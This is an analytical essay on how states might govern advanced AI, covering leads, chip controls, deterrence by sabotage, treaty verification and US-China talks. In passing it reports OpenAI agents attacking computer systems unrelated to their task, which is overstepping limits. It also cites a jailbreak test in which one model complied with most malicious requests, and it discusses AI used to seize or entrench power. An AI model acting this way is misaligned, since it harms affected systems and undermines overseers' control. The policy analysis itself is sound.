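| Nonproliferation with norms of use | A few powers keep the technology, agree how to use it and share the benefits | Strongest precedent | The few powers may still race one another |
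| Intrusive verification | States or an international agency limit development everywhere | Covers dangers that arise during development | Great powers may refuse to be inspected |
| International monopoly | One jointly owned body builds the most advanced AI | Less inspection, because outsiders may not build it at all | A state might capture the body, or the body might seize power |
| De facto hegemony | One country or company gets too far ahead for anyone to catch up | Rivals have less reason to race | Nothing guarantees that the winner will show restraint |

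Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) consider nonproliferation the most feasible approach because it requires the least from powerful countries. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. With AI, other countries could use advanced models over the internet without holding the weights, but the leading powers would have to keep the technology to themselves. The latest open-weight models make that look harder than it did in 2024. The leading powers would have to start by stopping their own companies from publishing weights.

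Verification would cover risks that a small group of countries might ignore, but a cap on development could leave many rivals just below the limit, all tempted to cheat. For a monopoly, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the unusual safeguard of putting its data centres where any major power could destroy them. They worry most about hegemony. They say the United States might have used its brief nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, and that the first country with transformative AI may show less restraint. The American case is weak evidence of how such a country would behave, because the United States had too few bombs during its monopoly to win quickly.

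Their most discouraging finding for verification is that no great power has clearly given up developing a powerful weapon for which it had no substitute. The great powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but they already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts had thought biological ones would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not work well, and the United States left it when such defences began to look more promising. The INF Treaty fits this pattern too, since both sides kept longer-range weapons that could reach the same targets.

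The finding is partly a matter of judgement, because it is easy to decide that a weapon was not very useful once a government has given it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also exaggerate how firmly great powers have resisted inspection. They list START and New START as relying on national technical means, but both treaties allowed inspectors onto military bases. Still, those treaties only limited how many nuclear weapons each side deployed, and did not require either side to give them up.

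Advanced AI has no obvious substitute, and a country that gave it up would lose economic growth as well as military power. Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits would be easiest to agree on before anyone gets far ahead, because governments that don't know who will win have more reason to protect the loser. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models may therefore make agreement easier. But the study of arms and patent races that Hatz describes also found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

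## Could one state or alliance govern advanced AI through its lead?

If closely matched rivals are dangerous, a possible answer is for one country to get well ahead in AI. It could then use part of its lead to slow down and make its systems safe. It could use the rest to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting its rules, and to press those that refuse. The plan doesn't require anyone to trust a rival or inspect its data centres.

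### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His military example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. They lost 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. He expects superintelligent systems to do military research so quickly that a lead of one to three years could matter as much as those decades did. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could overpower all rivals. He thinks it might even be able to find an enemy's submarines and destroy its nuclear forces without suffering retaliation.

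Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to work, because governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a few months' lead could mean winning permanently. A secret build-up would have gained little under the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of weapons, but a country that secretly broke a pause in AI might gain everything. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead, so that they can give up part of the lead, for example by stopping for six months at a critical point. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States and its allies would offer to leave its government alone and share AI's peaceful benefits if it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

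In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety rules, defend each other, and promise not to use AI for repression. Amodei hopes the benefits would gradually draw in almost every country. The design resembles the nuclear bargain of the 1970s, in which suppliers offered civilian technology to countries that accepted inspections and withheld it from the rest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead over China and argues that safety talks with Chinese experts are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

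Amodei now puts more weight on slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his emphasis because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wants outside evaluators working inside every leading company, a common pace among companies in democracies, and then coordination with China. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wants the United States to keep its chip controls while it talks to China. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to an Aalborg University course page.

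The argument for keeping a lead is strongest if the countries behind are less careful, because a cautious leader that stopped would let a reckless follower reach advanced AI first. Some evidence suggests that they are less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. When an American government centre used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and publishing test results is only a rough measure of care, but the difference in compliance is large enough to take seriously.

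### Twelve months of work with a six-month lead

Suppose the leading country is six months ahead and would have to stop improving its models for twelve months to make them safe. If its rival continues at full speed, the rival will catch up after six months and be six months ahead after twelve. To avoid falling behind, the leader has to lengthen its lead before it stops, persuade its rival to slow down, or skip half the safety work.

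If the leader is *L* months ahead and the rival moves at a fraction *v* of its normal speed, the leader can stop for *L*/*v* months before the rival catches up.

| Lead when the leader stops | Months available if the rival continues at full speed | At half speed | At quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

With a six-month lead, the leader can finish the safety work if the rival runs at half speed, either by agreement or for lack of chips. But by then the rival would have equally powerful systems without having done that work, and the leader would have nothing left to bargain with. If the leader needed another six months to negotiate or enforce rules, it would have to start 18 months ahead of a rival at full speed, or nine months ahead of one at half speed. Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead is about the right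 size for such a plan, but it is several times the present lead on most measures.

The same calculation applies to companies within the leading country. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety work. Amodei, its CEO, called this very substantial in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is about an eighth of the twelve months in the example. No American company can slow down on its own for as long as the national lead allows, because its domestic competitors would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. The government would have to restrain all of them together.

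The leader might have more time than the table suggests if its rival depends on copying. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on many answers from a better one. A company that relies on this will slow down when the leader stops releasing better models. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

### How the chip controls work

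Export controls on chips are the main tool for lengthening the lead. The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence for chips above set performance levels, and the rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The licence requirement also applies to companies headquartered in China when they operate elsewhere (BIS, 2026).

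American policy has changed direction. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip, to China. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of such sales. One condition limits shipments of each product to China to half the volume that its maker ships to American customers. Amodei told Bloomberg that the sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In March the Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. That would be about four times as much computing power as China could make for itself this year.

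The government tightened the rules again with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Morrison Foerster's legal briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. By a rough calculation, the threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because of the risk they will pass chips on. The same rule formally abolished a January 2025 plan for worldwide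 licensing, which would also have covered some model weights.

The controls have created a large gap in hardware. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained of shortages.

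Yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute should take 27 months to match the leader's current results, or less if its supply grows. Chinese companies have caught up much faster than that. They may be concentrating their chips on training while American companies use more of theirs to serve customers. They may also be copying, or using their chips more efficiently. And they have many chips that export controls were meant to deny them.

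Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Customs records point to Malaysia as one route. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. China's total supply is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares an estimate based on the number of chips with one based on the work they do. Both come to nearly three million H100 equivalents, but the article acknowledges that the errors may happen to cancel out.

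In October 2026 China drafted its own export controls on AI technology, which could let Beijing choose which countries get its best systems. A coalition that attracts members by offering them AI would then face a rival supplier that can do the same, much as Russia's reactor sales have weakened American bargaining over enrichment.

### Getting ahead safely

A country has to race to build a lead, and racing can make its systems less safe. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the research organisation RAND helped to commission, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Anthropic agrees that a neck-and-neck race would discourage careful testing,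 and treats this as a reason to get further ahead.

Both can be right about different stages. A two-year lead would relieve the pressure on a country that had one, but extending a six-month lead to two years would require taking more risks, unless the country did so entirely by slowing its rival. The country would also have to be willing to use up its lead by slowing down. Each month of delay would reduce the danger from its own systems but increase the danger from its rival, so officials who fear the rival will always have an argument for waiting a little longer before they slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will give up some of its lead voluntarily, but it is much less certain that a government would give up a year.

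Slowing a rival by force also makes it harder to persuade that rival to restrain itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back, which is a fair description of the plan. The United States and the Soviet Union also built weapons against each other while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union had caught up by the time it signed SALT I, and the treaty did not require it to stay behind.

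### When would a rival attack?

A government that expects permanent defeat may attack first. Aschenbrenner himself predicts "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because a country that is behind will have only a short time to disable the leader's data centres. He also worries about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He compares this to finding most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

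Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that would make such an attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. A simple calculation shows why belief matters so much. Let *D* be what a government would lose if its rival gained a decisive advantage, *q* the chance of that if it does nothing, *r* the chance if it attacks, and *W* the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile only if

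(*q* − *r*)*D* > *W*.

The table uses invented numbers and sets *D* at 100.

| What the government believes | Chance of defeat without an attack | Chance after an attack | Benefit of attacking | Expected cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat is likely, and sabotage would stop it | 80% | 30% | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| The same, but nuclear retaliation is likely | 80% | 30% | 50 | 80 | No |
| An attack would only delay the rival briefly | 80% | 75% | 5 | 20 | No |
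| AI will not be decisive | 20% | 10% | 10 | 20 | No |

An attack makes sense only if several things are true at once, which is somewhat reassuring. But leaders can only estimate these numbers, and their estimates may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders could attack out of fear of a capability that their rival will never have. In a summary of its work on the subject, RAND suggests that uncertainty could make leaders either desperate to act in time or reluctant to risk a war over a danger they can't measure.

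The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI will not remove the fear of nuclear retaliation. A country planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike could never test its plan under real conditions, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from networks. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country has less reason to strike first, because losing the AI race would not leave it defenceless. The country leading in AI would also gain less from its lead, because it could not safely impose rules on China or Russia by force, however far ahead it was, and would have to offer them something they wanted.

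The contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about what to do. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's systems are, so a faster and more open race might be safer, whereas Brundage thinks speed is the danger. Mueller lists three ways to discourage an attack: protecting data centres so that it would fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering the rival openness or a share of the technology. Threatening to retaliate is a weak deterrent to sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing to withstand shocks from AI, whoever leads, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. This is useful insurance for a country pursuing a lead, but it doesn't make the AI itself safer.

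### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang accept that rivals will be tempted to attack a project that aims at dominance, and they propose using that threat to keep the peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, each great power lets the others know that it will disable any such project. It could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Because each power expects this, none makes a serious attempt at dominance. They think the AI powers are already in this situation, since such projects are easy to sabotage. They would add controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and investment to keep the country competitive.

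IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that this expectation will lead China to sabotage the project, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Each claim depends on the ones before it, so doubts compound. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all three were true would be only 34% (0.7^3).

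MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. The threat of nuclear retaliation is meant to make striking first pointless, and the retaliation would follow an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government has to strike before the harm occurs, because it judges that a rival is getting too close. This resembles Israel's reasoning when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. AI developers could respond as Iraq did, by hiding their work, or they could fortify their data centres. Sabotage also works best against a model still in training, because an attacker can't bomb every copy of a finished one.

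*Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race because it would slow both sides, but warns that it could lead to war and would probably only delay the most advanced systems. If developers became good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, which would make every dispute far more dangerous. A leader also needs better security to stop a rival from stealing its models, and it can't easily get that security without making its AI projects harder to sabotage.

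In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of the threat of attack. His proposal needs much of the cooperation that MAIM is designed to work without.

### Power over everyone else

Even if the lead held, the systems were safe and no one attacked, one government or company would have power that nobody else could resist, including the citizens of its own country. Aschenbrenner describes how this could make a dictatorship permanent. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a revolt, but robots could be perfectly obedient. He is writing about China, but the same risk would apply to any government or company that controlled such robots.

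Amodei applies the point to democracies too. He worries that no government or company can safely have full control of AI, and that someone could seize power suddenly or in secret. He suggests that courts or a legal review panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that governments should not use such weapons against their own people. His company, Anthropic, has an independent trust meant to hold the company to its mission, and he wants the industry to go further. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. He doubts that the industry should be left to regulate itself.

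An alliance would spread power only if its members controlled some of the most capable AI systems themselves. Sharing chips with them would help them build their own. Members without such systems would depend on a few American companies and on the US government's permission. Britain was in this position when Congress cut it off from American atomic technology in 1946. A jointly owned project would give partners a firmer claim to the systems, but the leading state would have to give up much of its advantage to create one.

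### The precedent of 1945–1949

The American nuclear monopoly gives some reason to hope that a state leading in AI would show restraint. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its lead, although serious people urged it to. It also offered to hand the technology to an international body, though on terms that favoured itself. A democracy that considered using force to keep its lead in AI might face the same moral objections at home that a preventive war would have met then.

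But the United States gave up little by holding back, because it had too few bombs to win a war quickly. A country with the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner describes would be much more tempted to use it. Even with the bomb, the president also still needed soldiers, taxpayers and voters, who wanted the army home in 1945. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken this check on a leader's power.

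The US nuclear monopoly also offers little support for the idea that a lead will produce a deal. Aschenbrenner expects a rival that is clearly losing to negotiate. Stalin was much further behind in 1946 than China is now, and he built a bomb instead. American leadership on nuclear nonproliferation, which Aschenbrenner calls the only approach shown to work, also depended on Soviet help, long after the monopoly had ended.

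Those years also do not show that a trailing state will refrain from attacking the leader. The Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy American bomb plants, but China can launch cyberattacks on data centres and has missiles that could reach them.

The leader also has to know how long its lead will last. American intelligence expected the nuclear monopoly to last about twice as long as it did. If a government made the same proportional mistake about AI and paused development for twelve months of safety work, believing it was twelve months ahead, its rival would catch up after six months, when the work was half finished.

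## Could rivals agree to limit advanced AI, and could they check?

A government that can't be sure how long its lead will last could try to agree on limits with its rival instead. No such agreement exists for AI, but researchers have drafted several, mostly based on nuclear precedents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an inspection agency and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that follow its rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty that the United States and China would lead. A third design is a jointly owned international monopoly on the most advanced AI.

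Belfield and Scher et al. both measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, because inspectors can estimate that number from how many chips are used and how long they run. Scher et al. would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

| | Agency and chip agreement | Treaty capping training | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
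| What it bans | Large training runs that break safety rules; chip sales to countries outside the system | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that makes training more efficient | Advanced AI development by anyone except the joint body |
| Who inspects | An international agency, remotely at first | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body | The joint body, or an agency working with it |
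| What happens to a violator | It can't buy new advanced chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military attack | Left to the members, who could cut off chips or use force |
| Nuclear precedent | The IAEA and the NPT | The INF Treaty and START, with parts of the NPT | The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 |

### An agency with chips to offer

Belfield's plan starts with national laws requiring companies to report training runs above a threshold, then submit risk assessments, and eventually get a regulator's approval. When he wrote, governments had mostly settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations. An International AI Agency would align these laws and check that countries applied them. It would also promote peaceful uses of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

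The second half of the plan, a Secure Chips Agreement, gives countries a reason to comply. Its members would export the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant, much as Article III of the NPT makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. Belfield thinks this would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls. The dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas enriched uranium keeps indefinitely, so a country couldn't stockpile enough chips to ignore a later cut-off.

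But the plan offers little restraint between the two leading countries. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of fears of espionage and Chinese anger at the existing chip controls. Such an agency would help the allies coordinate their rules but give China no added reason to slow down.

### A treaty between the two leaders

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sees superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. They want to stop its development for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. They therefore propose a treaty for every country, with the United States and China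 as the founding members of its executive council.

The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for V3, a model from late 2024. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Within 120 days, governments would move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites.

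Members would first respond to violations with sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a violation could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the others would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's enrichment plants as a precedent. The precedent is discouraging because those attacks also deprived inspectors of most of their knowledge of the programme.

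The main weakness is that the executive council makes decisions only by consensus. It would have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block a search on their own territory. Each could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. This is the veto that Baruch tried to abolish. For the two strongest members, enforcement would depend on each side's own intelligence and its threat to disable the other's project. The treaty would still make that threat less dangerous than it is today, because both governments would have agreed on what counts as a violation and would already have inspectors in each other's declared data centres.

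A member would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with three months under the NPT, and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. This closes the loophole North Korea used only on paper, because a government that left to build superintelligence would not intend to give up its chips.

### One project for everyone

An international monopoly would simplify the search for violations, because any large training run outside the joint project would break the rules. The American consultants of 1946 had hoped to simplify the search for uranium violations in the same way.

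Belfield has worked out a more limited version, a joint project of the American government, its allies and Western AI companies. He thinks the F-35 fighter is a closer model for it than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, although people often call the idea a "CERN for AI". The United States led the F-35 programme, Lockheed Martin built the aircraft, and allies got access and contracts according to how much they paid. Belfield ranks a joint AI project above company and national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, but last for feasibility.

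The project would absorb the remaining Western efforts over time and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield rejects joint ownership with China as "neither feasible nor desirable", because the technology has too much military value and the espionage risk is too high. Without China, though, the project would have a monopoly only within the alliance. Beijing could object, as Gromyko did in 1947, that its rivals would hold the majority.

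Members could easily check what the joint project itself was doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that agreements to pool resources are already verifiable because members help to run the institution. But to maintain a monopoly, members would also need to know that nobody was training a rival model in secret, which would require the same search for hidden chips as Scher's treaty.

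### Counting chips and watching them

Inspectors would start at the few factories that make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues note that two or three companies also make most of the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could give each new chip an identity number and follow it through every sale until they saw it destroyed. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a register. Chips already in use are harder to trace, and governments would have to look for them using sales records, electricity data and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

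The next layer is inspecting the data centres. Cameras and meters can record power, heat and network traffic without anyone reading what the chips compute. Chips exchange much more data when they train a model together than when they answer users' questions, so inspectors could require slow cables between them. The data centre could still run existing models, but training new ones would be very hard. Like the scanner at the Soviet missile factory, this measure targets only what the agreement forbids. It would become less reliable if developers learned to train models over slow connections.

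Inspectors could also require operators to record every job, and then rerun a random sample themselves. If an operator falsified 5% of its records to hide a forbidden run, and rerunning a job always exposed a false record, 45 samples would give about a 90% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95^45), whatever the size of the data centre.

Chips could handle some of the reporting automatically. One method is to send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Belfield describes other chips that would need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working, or would start a large run only with the approval of several governments. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing versions secure enough against a capable state would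 take two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips could take another year or two.

The last layer of verification is monitoring the people who build AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Inspectors could interview them and notice if many changed jobs at once. The treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which IAEA safeguards do not. Satellites and spies would provide further evidence, as they do for nuclear weapons.

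These layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four had an independent 40% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87% (1 − 0.6^4). But a government that builds inside a military base with carefully chosen staff may defeat several layers at once, which could bring the chance much closer to 40%.

### Fifty thousand hidden chips

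Suppose a country owns a million chips like the H100 and declares 95% of them. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about 40% of its rated speed. The 50,000 hidden chips together deliver 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes them

10^26 / (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

An inventory that is 95% complete would therefore still leave enough chips uncounted for a very large secret training run. Inspectors would also have to work quickly, because the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for gathering up the chips is long enough for two such runs.

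Estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China differ by far more than 50,000, so inspectors would lack the reliable starting total that the IAEA tries to establish for uranium.

A secret site with 50,000 chips would still be hard to hide because it would draw around 70 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. The next table combines the speed assumed above with Scher and colleagues' rough judgement of how easily inspectors could find data centres of different sizes.

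| Chips in one place | How easy to find | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 289 days | 79 years |

To enforce a limit of 10^26, inspectors would mostly need to find sites with 10,000 chips or more, which intelligence agencies can probably do already. A limit of 10^24 is safer but much harder to check, because 1,000 chips could break it in a month. A government could also split its 50,000 hidden chips among 50 small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to find small data centres to enforce even the higher limit.

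### What would inspectors learn?

Coe and Vaynman found that arms inspections can fail because they reveal too much to a rival. Revealing locations is less of a problem for AI than it was for truck-mounted missiles. Satellites can already see the largest data centres, so an attacker would learn little from an inspection about where to aim. But collecting chips in fewer places would make them easier to destroy, and Scher and colleagues count that as an advantage.

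The contents of a data centre are much more sensitive, because an inspector might copy a model's weights. Training methods are valuable too, and the same chips may be processing medical records or military intelligence. Under Scher's draft, inspectors could not remove any data from the site. But the technical body would receive the developer's code and would have to pass everything it learned to both the US and Chinese governments. While the treaty held, nobody could use those methods in a large training run. If it collapsed, the country that had been behind would have gained a great deal. This gives the country that is ahead a reason to refuse the treaty.

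Harack and colleagues suggest a way to check compliance while revealing less. Special-purpose devices in each data centre would record what the chips did. A separate data centre, whose hardware and software both governments had checked, would then analyse the records and release only the answer, such as whether a run had stayed below the limit. Neither government would see the other's code. This would be very useful if it worked, but each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the shared machines.

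### A limit that weakens every year

Even with perfect inspections, a fixed limit on operations would restrict AI ability less each year. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year, slightly faster than the halving every nine months in the earlier example. The table applies the faster rate to a model that needs 10^26 operations today and a secret run of 58 days.

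| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Hidden chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 16,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 620 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 69 |

In just over four years, a developer could legally train this model under a limit of 10^24 operations, and in six years a violator could train it on a cluster that inspectors would struggle to find. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is almost two years' progress at the usual rate.

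Scher's group responds in two ways. The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the executive council would have to agree. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. They compare this ban to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a cap on training can't last without the ban.

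A research ban would be harder to enforce now than when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on stopping new training. If AI has since begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei says, a laboratory could do forbidden research by running existing models on chips it has declared to inspectors. Inspectors would then have to check what people ask the models to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a training run.

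### What could work within five years

Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and the use of AI for secret military work. They still concluded that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. Some of these agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would need large investments. They also concluded that technical and political obstacles will probably rule out some agreements, especially detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons, and that research and policy changes made soon would make later agreements cheaper and less risky to verify.

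| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI's risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
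| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Belfield's later stages and Scher's treaty both depend on regulating what data centres do, which governments couldn't verify when the report came out. The five-year estimate for developing verification systems assumes a serious effort. If one began today, the systems would be ready around the end of 2031, and by then a model that takes 10^26 operations now might need less than 10^24. Scher and colleagues would start without these systems, by stationing inspectors at the data centres and switching off any chips whose use nobody could check. This would be quicker but would cost the chips' owners far more.

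### The hotline and the Shenzhen talks

Governments have so far agreed only to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China decided to resume discussions of AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. China therefore has reason to be careful about what it says in them.

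An American mistake may have made the matter more urgent. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, recounts a CNN report from 18 September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the analyst's report and stopped the operation. Two days after the CNN story, American and Chinese negotiators met in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the negotiators discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Neither government has connected the talks to the ship incident.

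On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that they did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Huxiu's columnist thinks who decides that an incident is serious enough is still unresolved. The American trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda.

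The direct alert channel between the US and China was still under development as of 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. The two governments also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which could eventually help them agree on what to limit.

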